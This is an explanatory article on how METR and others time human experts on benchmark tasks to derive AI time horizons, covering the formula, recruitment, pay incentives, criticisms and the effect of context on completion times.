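# Human completion times as a yardstick for AI: how experts are timed on benchmark tasks and what can go wrong

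## Why are people timed on the tasks given to AI systems?

A human completion time is how long a skilled person needs to finish a task that an AI system also attempts. Evaluators pay software engineers, machine learning researchers and security specialists to do the tasks, and record how long they take. The best-known collection of these times belongs to METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that charts AI progress in hours of human work. People who say that AI can now do a week's work are relying on that chart, and therefore on how long METR's human participants took.

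The tasks come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the results. The score is usually a percentage, such as 62% for a model that solved 62 of 100 problems. This is fine for ranking two models that took the same test, but poor for nearly everything else people want from it. A rise from 40% to 60% may be a small improvement on one benchmark and an enormous one on another, depending on which additional tasks the model solved, and nobody can tell which from the percentage alone.

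Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper behind the chart, list further problems with benchmarks. Many benchmark tasks are artificial, not work that anyone would pay for. Some benchmark makers keep questions because current models get them wrong, as happened with the well-known question sets HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, so a low score partly reflects how the questions were chosen. Once models get nearly everything right, a benchmark no longer separates a good model from a better one. No ordinary test is much use for comparing GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model that writes complex programs. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* argues that nobody can forecast how future systems will score on benchmarks hard enough to challenge them, because nobody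 has built those benchmarks yet.

One remedy is to give the same tasks to people and use their measured performance as a human baseline. An accuracy baseline is the share of tasks that people get right, and a time baseline is how long they take. OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer chores, has both. Epoch AI, a research group, put human accuracy at about 73% and the median human time at about 112 seconds, at a point in 2025 when the best AI systems scored a little over 40%. The accuracy baseline shows that the systems were behind people, and that people don't score 100% either. The time baseline shows that the systems were failing more than half of a set of chores that typically take a person about two minutes. In the same months, METR was finding that the best systems could complete about half of programming tasks that take people an hour. Without the human times, readers couldn't see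 how odd it is that the systems did no better on the much shorter tasks.

An accuracy baseline also becomes much less useful once models pass it, because it can then show only that they outperform people. A time baseline gives each task a number before any AI system has tried it, and that number remains meaningful as models improve, as long as evaluators can find longer tasks and people willing to do them.

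### What the times are for

Evaluators mostly use human time to rate how hard a task is. Among the METR tasks, for example, picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds, and looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes when the programmer has to infer the rules from examples. Rewriting a slow program for testing stock trades so that it runs thirty times faster on a graphics processor takes eight hours. Kwa and colleagues judge that at around an hour, tasks start to look like stand-alone projects with some economic value.

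Item Response Theory, an older way of rating difficulty from psychometrics, infers how hard a question is from who gets it right. METR used much of the same method but based its difficulty ratings on human completion times instead of the models' own results. This gives difficulty a meaningful unit. An outsider can understand "about an hour for a professional" but not a difficulty of 1.7 on a psychometric scale, and an hour means roughly the same thing for a cybersecurity puzzle as for a data-cleaning job. However, human times are not guaranteed to track how difficult tasks are for machines.

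Human time can also serve as a fixed limit. In RE-Bench, METR's suite of seven research engineering tasks in machine learning, participants have eight hours and are scored on their results, so evaluators can compare how far people and AI systems get in the same time. Kwa and colleagues' 2025 study instead relied on how long people take to succeed at a task. To include RE-Bench, they rated every task in it at eight hours and counted an AI run as a success if it reached the average score of human runs that had lasted between seven and nine hours.

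The remaining use is the one that a manager would think of first, comparing speed or cost. Divide the human time by the machine's time and the result is a speed-up. Multiply the human time by a wage and the result is a price to set against the computing bill. (A benchmark can also skip the clock and go straight to prices. SWE-Lancer, which appeared at about the same time as METR's paper, consists of 1,400 freelance programming jobs from the Upwork marketplace, with real payouts of more than $1 million in total.)

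An error in the human times has different effects in each case. If every recorded time is twice what it should be, every speed-up and saving will also appear twice as large as it should. METR's ratings of AI systems double too, but their yearly growth rate does not change, because every model's rating is off by the same factor. Kwa and colleagues rely on this when they argue that their trend would still matter if the absolute figures were wrong by a factor of ten. Their argument assumes that the error is the same proportion on every task, so it does not cover a proportional error that grows with the length of the task.

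### From Ngo's proposal to METR's time horizon

The idea of describing an AI system by a length of human time comes from *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023). Ngo proposed a sliding scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people usually treat as a threshold that a system has either crossed or not. On this scale, a system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI would have to beat people at recognising objects or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at taking exams, writing short articles and doing most white-collar tasks, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup or writing a new operating system. Ngo judged that the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, were close to being one-minute AGIs, and were a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

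The scale was based on a hunch that staying coherent over a long task is hard for both people and machines. Ngo also gave reasons specific to machines. The longer a language model works on something, the further it drifts from the kind of text it was trained on, and training on long tasks takes more computing power and calendar time.

The time limit in this scheme applies only to the people. A commenter objected that a physicist like Ed Witten can answer in one second questions on string theory that no AI could answer at all. Ngo replied that the point was to compare what AI systems can do in any amount of time with what humans can do in a bounded amount. He also thought it was unfair to ask only about an expert's own specialised questions, since the one second leaves out the years of study behind the answer. In another exchange under the post, Ngo was asked how fast t would grow. He offered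 a "very haphazard" guess of a factor of ten every year and a half, which is a doubling about every five and a half months. The questioner expected slower growth at first and then an acceleration.

Kwa and colleagues made Ngo's proposal measurable and narrowed it considerably. They credit Ngo and point to similar ideas in earlier work by Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra. In place of "most cognitive tasks", they used 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 97 came from the HCAST suite and take from one minute to 30 hours, seven came from RE-Bench, and 66 came from SWAA and take one to 30 seconds. An AI system had to reach a set score rather than beat most experts, and t became the time experts actually needed rather than the time they were allowed.

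### The formula

Each task first needs a single human time. METR recruits professionals, whom it calls baseliners, with about five years' experience on average. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful baseliners' times, which means averaging the logarithms of the times and converting the result back into a time. If three baseliners succeed in one hour, one hour and eight hours, the ordinary average is three hours and twenty minutes, while the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 1 × 8, or two hours. One very slow attempt therefore affects the geometric mean less. The geometric mean also suits the formula that follows, which uses the logarithm of time.

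METR then runs each AI system on each task several times (about eight in the 2025 study), marks every run as a success or a failure, and fits this curve:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. METR knows t beforehand and estimates h, the quantity it wants, along with β by finding the values that best match the system's successes and failures. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Large negative numbers give probabilities near 0, large positive numbers give probabilities near 1, and zero gives exactly one half. When a task's human time equals the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted chance of success is 50%, which is why h is called the 50% time horizon.

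Because the curve uses logarithms of time, doubling a task's length always lowers a system's odds of success by the same factor, whether the increase is from five minutes to ten or from five hours to ten. β sets the size of that factor. If β is large, the system completes almost every task below its horizon and almost none above it, and if β is small, its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer.

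A system with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.85 has about a 24% chance of succeeding at a task that takes people four hours, four times its horizon. With natural logarithms, log 60 − log 240 is −1.386. Multiplying that by 0.85 gives −1.178, and σ(−1.178) is about 0.24.

The same curve also gives the task length for a chosen chance of success. For an 80% chance, σ must equal 0.8, so its input must be 1.386. Dividing by 0.85 gives 1.631, so the task must be shorter than the horizon by a factor of e^1.631, or about 5.1. For a 60-minute horizon, that is a task of just under 12 minutes.

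| Human time of the task | Predicted success (h = 60 minutes, β = 0.85) |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 64% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 36% |
| 4 hours | 24% |
| 8 hours | 15% |

The value of 0.85 is an illustration, but a realistic one, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. At 99% reliability, the same curve gives this one-hour system a horizon of about 16 seconds. Epoch AI did a similar calculation with a slightly steeper curve, also got less than a minute, and offered this as one reason why systems with a one-hour horizon had automated so little. The far end of a fitted curve is too uncertain to support that explanation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its measurements, omits 99% figures because they would require many more very short tasks and a few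 broken tasks could swing the result. The drop from 50% to 80% rests on much firmer data, and it is large enough to matter to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

### What a horizon is, and where horizons stand

A time horizon is a level of task difficulty expressed in hours. It doesn't measure how long the AI system itself takes or how long it can run unattended. A system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time, and METR notes on its page that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR publishes no exact machine times because these vary with the company hosting the model and the software around it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a remark by MIT Technology Review that people have often misinterpreted the chart,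 and the use of hours as the unit must be part of the reason.

The 50% is also an average across tasks of that length, not the system's chance of success on each one. Much of the uncertainty about whether it will succeed comes from which task it is given. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

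A task's length also has to be measured over one connected piece of work. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out and finish in an hour. It would count debugging a complicated system as a long task if each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

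On this scale, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in the spring of 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with signs of faster growth since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 reached four hours and 50 minutes, a result that a METR researcher discusses in the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning on its page that its tasks could not support measurements above 16 hours.

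In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On the trend of doubling every seven months, o3's 110 minutes would have grown to only about 13 hours by November 2026. But fewer people have been timed on longer tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, noted in March that the suite at the time had far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and that the human times for long tasks were more often guesses.

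## How is an expert's time on a task recorded?

Nearly all of METR's measured times above one minute come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a suite that David Rein and colleagues at METR described in a 2025 paper. For their time-horizon study of the same year, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Of these, 249 were on SWAA, whose tasks take only a few seconds, so they added almost nothing to the total time. The other 558, on HCAST and RE-Bench, averaged about four and a half hours each.

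Only a handful of people are still timed on each task. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give about four attempts per task as typical. The number is small mainly because of money. One of the 2025 study's authors put the spending on baselining at over $150,000, in the discussion under an online post titled *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. At $100 an hour, four attempts at a forty-hour task would cost $16,000 before bonuses. Long tasks also call for rarer specialists, who fail more often, as Rein explained on AXRP.

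### Recruitment and matching

Witkin's critical article *Against the METR graph* (January 2026) quotes the HCAST paper's description of the baseliners. METR recruited 140 of them, mostly through its staff's professional networks. They typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. They made 563 attempts, about four each.

METR did not strictly require credentials from applicants. In its recruitment notice, *Contractor Software Engineers*, it offers to judge them by their performance on a paid sample task that takes between 15 minutes and eight hours. Those who pass work remotely and choose their own hours.

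METR staff then decide by hand who gets which task. Rein said on AXRP that the aim is to time people who would plausibly do such work in real life. The HCAST paper acknowledges that people sometimes got tasks only loosely related to their expertise. Even someone with the right background may never have used the one tool that the task depends on. People mismatched in either way take longer than a specialist would, or fail.

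METR's recorded times could also be biased if it tends to give its strongest people the hardest tasks. Suppose they work twice as fast as the others. METR would then record four hours for a task that would take an ordinary baseliner eight, but still record ten minutes for a ten-minute task. If an AI system's horizon grew from the short task to the long one, METR would record a 24-fold improvement, whereas ordinary baseliners' times would give a 48-fold improvement. This bias might change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, could not test for it and asked METR for the necessary data.

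### One attempt from start to finish

The baseliner gets the task in the same form as an AI system does. There are written instructions, from a sentence or two up to a few paragraphs, and usually some starting files such as code, data or documentation. There is a place to enter the answer and a program that scores it. In the 2025 study, people and AI systems both worked in Vivaria, METR's own open-source platform for running such tests, so that neither side had tools that the other lacked. (METR has since moved its AI runs to Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. Two of the five AI systems that it compared did significantly better on Vivaria, but the horizons differed by less than their margins of error.)

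METR asks baseliners to finish as quickly as possible. They may search the internet but may not use language models, because their times would then partly depend on how good the model was. METR records their screens and audio, which lets staff check for cheating. Kwa and colleagues discarded attempts in which people had used forbidden AI tools. RE-Bench participants were allowed to use AI tools.

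Many tasks are scored as right or wrong. Others are scored between 0 and 1, and for these METR picks a target by hand, tells the baseliner to reach it, and holds AI systems to the same target. The target affects how long the task takes. For example, making the slow stock-trading program ten times faster instead of thirty would presumably take less than eight hours. On HCAST tasks, a single mistake rarely does much harm, but submitting an answer too early is an exception, so a careful person has reason to spend time checking first.

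METR paid people for up to eight hours on a task, and the HCAST contributor says this limit was mostly a cut-off in practice. Someone who needs twelve hours is therefore usually recorded as having failed, rather than as having taken twelve hours. This is one reason METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 suite.

METR removes failed attempts and those with other problems. Of roughly 460 attempts on the HCAST tasks in the 2025 study, it kept 286. It also left out the runs that its own staff and others had made to confirm that every task was possible, because many of these had not followed the same rules. METR uses the geometric mean of the remaining times as the task's human time. Kwa and colleagues found that this predicts AI success better than an ordinary average does. According to METR (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa on the limitations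 of time horizons, an ordinary average would have made the times about 25% longer. METR also revised the human times of 26 existing tasks when it enlarged the suite.

### What the clock catches besides the work

On HCAST, the recorded time runs from reading the instructions to submitting the answer, excluding breaks. Baseliners may take breaks whenever they like and can keep thinking about the problem during them, so the recorded time can leave out some of the thinking. It also includes a good deal of time that has little to do with the task.

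Kwa and colleagues watched the recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, people often spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If METR lists such a task at ten minutes, the work itself may have taken between two and a half and seven and a half minutes.

Some of this is legitimate, because anyone who takes on a job has to read the brief, and the AI system gets the same brief. But learning METR's submission procedure isn't part of any job outside METR, and Kwa and colleagues accept that this makes their times for short tasks hard to interpret.

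A fixed overhead also affects the growth rate, unlike an error that doubles every recorded time. Suppose reading and submitting take five minutes on every task, and a series of AI systems moves from a horizon of ten minutes to one of two hours. On the recorded times, that is a twelvefold improvement, or about 3.6 doublings. Without the overhead, the systems have gone from five minutes of work to 115, a factor of 23, or about 4.5 doublings. A doubling time of seven months based on METR's recorded times would then be about five and a half months without the overhead. The overhead therefore makes progress look slower than it is while horizons are in the range of minutes, but it has little effect between two hours and eight.

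The recordings also showed people spending over a quarter of their time refreshing their memory, for example on how to set up port forwarding (a way of routing network traffic), even though METR had designed the tasks to need little background knowledge. Someone who did that kind of work every day would skip much of this, so the recorded times are longer than a practised specialist's would be. A sample of 50 attempts is too small to show whether the share of time spent this way is the same on long tasks as on short ones, and so whether it affects the growth rate.

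### Tasks that last seconds

The usual setup adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds to each timing. That is negligible for a four-hour task but too large for SWAA, where some tasks take less than two seconds. Kwa and colleagues therefore built a separate web app for SWAA and used METR employees with relevant expertise as baseliners.

The tasks are single steps from a software engineer's day. In three of the five groups, the person chooses from a list the file most likely to contain a password, the team that should investigate an alert, or the action a request calls for. In the other two, the person supplies a missing word of code or the answer to a sum. The clock starts after the person has read the general instructions and stops as soon as they respond, so the recorded time covers only reading and answering the question.

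On the multiple-choice tasks, people get one choice, so they can't click through the options at random. On the fill-in tasks, they can keep trying until they get it right or decide to skip, so a mistake adds to their time but doesn't end the attempt. METR timed each multiple-choice task four times and each fill-in task three times. People succeeded in 236 of the 249 attempts, partly because METR had dropped five of its original 71 tasks after more than one person failed them.

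METR's scale thus changes both its timing method and its baseliners somewhere between 30 seconds, where SWAA ends, and one minute, where HCAST begins. A job that takes 40 seconds once a person has understood it would be recorded as little more than 40 seconds under SWAA's method, but as 100 seconds under HCAST's if reading and submitting took a minute. A comparison between a system from the SWAA era and one from the HCAST era spans this change.

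It makes little difference to the long-run trend. Kwa points out in the 2026 note that the slope is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. Horizons grew more than three-thousandfold between GPT-2 and o3, so even a large error at the bottom of the scale is small by comparison. It would matter more in a study of only the systems around the join, where METR has few tasks anyway.

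### What the pay rewards

METR's recruitment notice offers $100 an hour plus two bonuses. Everyone who completes a task gets $50 for each hour that baseliners take on average. The fastest person to complete it gets a further $100 for each of those hours. Terms varied during the project, and Witkin quotes the HCAST paper as reporting pay of $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour.

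Suppose three people complete a task in two, four and six hours, and a fourth gives up after one hour. The average is four hours if it counts only those who finish. Under the notice's terms, they are paid as follows.

| Result | Hourly pay | Completion bonus | Speed bonus | Total | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes in 2 hours | $200 | $200 | $400 | $800 | $400 |
| Finishes in 4 hours | $400 | $200 | none | $600 | $150 |
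| Finishes in 6 hours | $600 | $200 | none | $800 | $133 |
| Gives up after 1 hour | $100 | none | none | $100 | $100 |

The fastest and the slowest person both earn $800. A baseliner who has no hope of being the fastest, and nothing else to do that day, earns more by taking six hours than by taking four. A baseliner with another task waiting does better to move on, because two more hours on either task pay $200, but the next task also offers a chance at its bonuses.

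Hourly pay lengthens the times if work is scarce, and bonuses shorten them if people think they can earn one. A baseliner who is stuck also has a reason to quit, because an easier task pays the same hourly rate and offers a better chance of a bonus. Kwa and colleagues report that their payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early for this reason, and Rein called it a "perverse incentive" on AXRP. Because METR drops failed attempts, when struggling people quit, the remaining times come from those for whom the task went well, and the average falls.

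The reward for being fastest grows with the length of the task, from about $17 on a ten-minute task to $800 on an eight-hour one, so pay probably has little effect on how long people take on the short tasks. Where a task has a continuous score, under the notice, the larger bonus goes to the person with the highest score instead of the fastest. This rewards people for continuing to improve an answer that is already good enough.

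For some tasks, the only incentive was to report longer times. The HCAST contributor wrote a task and had to recruit a tester for it, and both were paid more if the tester reported more hours. No baseliner ever completed that task, so METR's own figure for it relied on the tester's report. The contributor insists that both were honest but remains uneasy about how much METR took on trust.

### Witkin's objections

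Witkin thinks METR's recruitment and its pay each invalidate its results. On recruitment, Witkin objects that about three people per task, drawn from one social network and often timed on several tasks each, cannot represent software engineers in general, let alone humans. METR has nonetheless described its chart as showing how long tasks take "humans".

The figure of three is slightly too low because Witkin divides 286 successful attempts by all 97 HCAST tasks in the study, including 21 that had no measured time. The other 76 had nearly four successes each on average. This is still very few, and the sample does seem to have been narrow. METR's recruitment notice was open to anyone who could do the work, but one place it appeared was the website of Effective Altruism New Zealand, part of a movement in which concern about AI risk is common.

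It is harder to say whether a narrow sample makes the times shorter or longer. Graduates of leading universities who have passed a trial task are probably faster than the average programmer, but Kwa notes that top engineers, such as those at AI labs, would be faster than METR's baseliners. METR wanted competent people and did not try to recruit a representative sample. The times are therefore best read as those of capable contractors new to the task, a narrower group than the word "humans" suggests, as Witkin points out.

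Witkin objects that METR paid people more for taking longer while measuring how long they took. Witkin calls this the worst thing one can do in such a study, and notes that most software engineers earn a salary. Only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus, so Witkin thinks the average baseliner would still have earned more by going slowly.

Successful baseliners had a fair chance at the speed bonus, though. With 286 successes on 76 tasks, a little over a quarter of successful attempts were the fastest on their task. On the notice's terms, a one-in-four chance at the bonus for a four-hour task is worth about $100, roughly what a baseliner would gain by taking an extra hour. Witkin also leaves out the option of moving on to another task, which shortens the recorded times and which Kwa and colleagues had identified as a problem with their scheme. The pay rules alone don't show whether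 the scheme lengthened or shortened the recorded times overall. Witkin's claim that the times are certainly too long rests more on the 50 recordings, which support it well for short tasks, where reading and submitting take up much of the recorded time.

METR had not commented by the time the article appeared. The closest thing to a reply is Kwa's note, a general response to the method's critics that doesn't mention hourly pay. Kwa accepts that different conventions for human times could move the horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, but calls METR's choices reasonable judgement calls and says consistency mattered most. Consistency protects the growth rate if the pay distorts long and short tasks alike. There is no particular reason to expect that, because the bonuses are larger on long tasks and people give up on them more often. Consistency also doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether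 a task really takes four hours.

A reader commenting on the Transformer article suggested that Witkin write down a prediction that people under different incentives would be faster, and that METR or another group test it. Witkin agreed to consider it but was busy. In a small version of the test, four people could each do a dozen one-hour tasks for an hourly wage while another four did them for a fixed fee. The work would take about 96 hours and cost just under $10,000 at METR's advertised rate. That would be enough to detect a large effect of how people are paid, but not a small one.

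## Whose time counts as expert time?

METR calls the people it times experts, a word that covers several advantages. One is general skill, or how quickly and accurately someone works. Another is knowledge of the field, such as how a statistical method works or what a common tool does. A third is context, which Kwa and colleagues define as information that experienced employees use but that the task description leaves out and most outside experts lack. Their example is a maintainer, one of the people in charge of a software package, fixing a bug in it. The maintainer may guess the cause from earlier bugs, find the faulty code quickly, and know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

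One request from METR's own work shows how each of these can change the time. The request was little more than a complaint that "the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs". Bootstrapping estimates how uncertain a result is by redrawing the data at random many times. A skilled programmer can write the fix quickly once it is clear what the code should do, but may have to learn about bootstrapping first. Even someone who knows it well has to find where this code does it and work out which weights METR wants. A METR maintainer needed 20 minutes. A baseliner spent 113 minutes, and the result still needed changes before METR could use it.

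Kwa and colleagues think METR's baseliners are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens their completion times, but have much less context than the average employee, which lengthens them. METR therefore chooses tasks that need little context. It also matches people to tasks, because skill in one area doesn't carry over to every other. Joel Becker, a METR researcher, has described the RE-Bench tasks as beyond his own abilities, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer's summary of his 2025 talk.

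### METR's experiment on its own code

To test the effect of context, METR used five recent issues, or requests for changes, from an internal code repository. The issues were real work that staff needed done and were too new for the AI models to have seen in training. METR split one issue that contained two unrelated jobs, making six tasks in total. Maintainers fixed all six, and outside baseliners attempted four.

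The maintainers then scored each fix as if a colleague had submitted it. A fix got 1 if they could merge it unchanged, 0.75 if they had only quibbles, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

| Task | Maintainer's time | Baseliner's time | Ratio | Baseliner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error about a missing file | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 1 |
| Reweighting in the bootstrapping | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | about 5.5 | 0.25 |
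| Half of the split issue (a slight variant for the baseliner) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 1 |
| Simple comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 0.75 |

Kwa and colleagues summarise this as a gap of 5 to 18 times. The low end comes from the bootstrapping task, where the baseliner's fix wasn't good enough to merge. If METR counted only successful attempts, as it does for HCAST, the range would be 14 to 18.6 times.

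METR also ran three AI models on the tasks, usually five or six times each. The models did worse than the maintainers' times would suggest. For example, adding the comments took a maintainer less than five minutes, but no model managed it in about 30 runs. Kwa and colleagues found that the baseliners' times predicted the models' performance much better.

The table below applies the horizon formula to the four tasks that have both times, to show how far apart the two predictions are. It uses the horizons METR had measured for these models and the β of 0.85 from the earlier example.

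| Model | Horizon | Predicted success, maintainers' times | Predicted success, baseliners' times | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 55% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 29 minutes | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 80% | 34% | 43% |

An average score isn't quite a success rate, because a flawed fix can earn partial credit, but the difference between the two predictions is far too large for that to matter. On these tasks, a model's horizon is a rough measure of what it can do compared with a capable newcomer, but it greatly overstates what the model can do compared with a maintainer. METR now recommends this interpretation on its results page, describing a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours, while someone who already knows the project may need less time.

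It is hard to say how much less. The extra minutes that the baseliners needed (76, 93, 64 and 88) vary less than the ratios do, as one would expect if newcomers mostly need a fixed 80 minutes or so to find their way around the code. A job that takes a maintainer eight hours would then take a newcomer about nine hours and twenty minutes. If newcomers always took twelve times as long, it would take them 96 hours. The true figure is probably in between, since a bigger job usually touches more of the code. The experiment can't narrow this down, because no baseliner attempted the only task that took a maintainer several hours (235 minutes).

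The baseliners and the models also struggled for different reasons. Baseliners often lacked field knowledge. One had to ask about DVC, a tool the repository uses to manage its data, and another needed a reminder about bootstrapping. The models knew the tools and techniques but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. Some of the baseliners' extra time therefore came from gaps in knowledge that the models didn't have, and a newcomer who knew the tools would have been faster. If the baseliners had taken half as long, the formula would predict 48% for o1, which is closer to its actual 43% than the original prediction of 34%. So the experiment separates newcomers from maintainers, but it can't show which kind of newcomer best matches an AI system.

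The experiment is also very small, with four pairs of times from one repository and three models from 2024. Its main finding is believable because the gap is so large and because people who have never seen a codebase would plausibly need time to learn it. The exact ratios are much less reliable, too much so to convert today's horizons into maintainers' hours.

### When more time is not enough

The baseliners could make up for most of what they didn't know by spending longer, but this isn't always possible in other fields. Before their work on HCAST, David Rein and colleagues created GPQA (2023), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting errors that they recognised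 in hindsight. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent over 30 minutes per question on average.

Each question has four options, so blind guessing would get 25%. If people guess at random whenever they don't know, the outsiders knew the answers to about 12% of the questions and the experts to about 53%. Roughly two thirds of the outsiders' correct answers would then be guesses, so timing only their correct answers would mostly measure how long they search before guessing.

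A lack of field knowledge therefore can't always be expressed as a number of extra minutes. A programmer who is new to a project can still serve as a reference person for one of METR's repository issues, because the recorded time at least includes the work of solving it. But the time someone from outside the field spends on a GPQA question is a poor measure of how long the question takes, so a person new to the whole field isn't a usable reference.

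### May the expert use AI?

METR let people use AI on RE-Bench, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the human scores, making them harder for AI systems to match. The size of the effect depends on how much AI helps people, which METR has tried to measure among developers with plenty of context.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and reported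 their own times, including time spent on changes after a colleague's review.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and after the study they still thought it had shortened them by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%.

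Context seems to be part of the explanation. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of tasks the developers knew well, though Becker and colleagues call the evidence for this moderate. One developer said the team knew about an odd case where new code had to stay compatible with old data, but it was very hard to explain this to the model. Another was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points in a programmer's work) for the first time and thought the task would have taken three hours longer without AI. The AI could supply field knowledge a developer lacked, but it couldn't replace the context the developer already had. It would presumably have helped METR's baseliners more, since they had to look up tools like DVC.

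METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimate in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that this time AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the bigger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

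Some developers refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did told METR (2026) that they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse. Developers who used AI agents often did something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken them.

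The tasks on which AI saves the most time are therefore the most likely to be missing, and METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, is consistent with this. It estimates a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. But no reanalysis can include the tasks that nobody submitted. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI now speeds developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

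The same reluctance could affect who agrees to be a baseliner. HCAST baseliners have to give up AI on every task, while developers in the trial had to do so on only about half. People who rely heavily on AI will be the least willing to do this at a given rate of pay, so those who accept may become less and less typical of the profession.

### Choosing a reference person

Whom to time depends on how the completion time will be used. An unaided newcomer who knows the field is the best choice for tracking AI progress over several years. Such a person starts with the same instructions and files as the AI system, and evaluators can hire one for almost any task. METR's repository experiment also suggests that newcomers' times predict AI success better than insiders' times do. The weakness of this choice is that companies give relatively little of their work to newcomers.

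Insiders' times are more useful for estimating how much labour AI will save. If a maintainer can make a fix in five minutes, it doesn't matter that a contractor would need 81. METR's maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to score one AI attempt. If they have to do the job themselves whenever the AI fails, handing over a five-minute fix saves time only if the AI succeeds more than 70% of the time. Easy fixes were quicker to check, which would lower this threshold somewhat in practice, but writing the request also takes time. Having contractors check the work wouldn't solve this, because they took eight minutes per attempt and their scores were much less consistent than the maintainers'.

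An insider's standard can also make strong models look much less impressive. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. The test measured quality rather than speed, but it compared AI with the people who would otherwise do the job.

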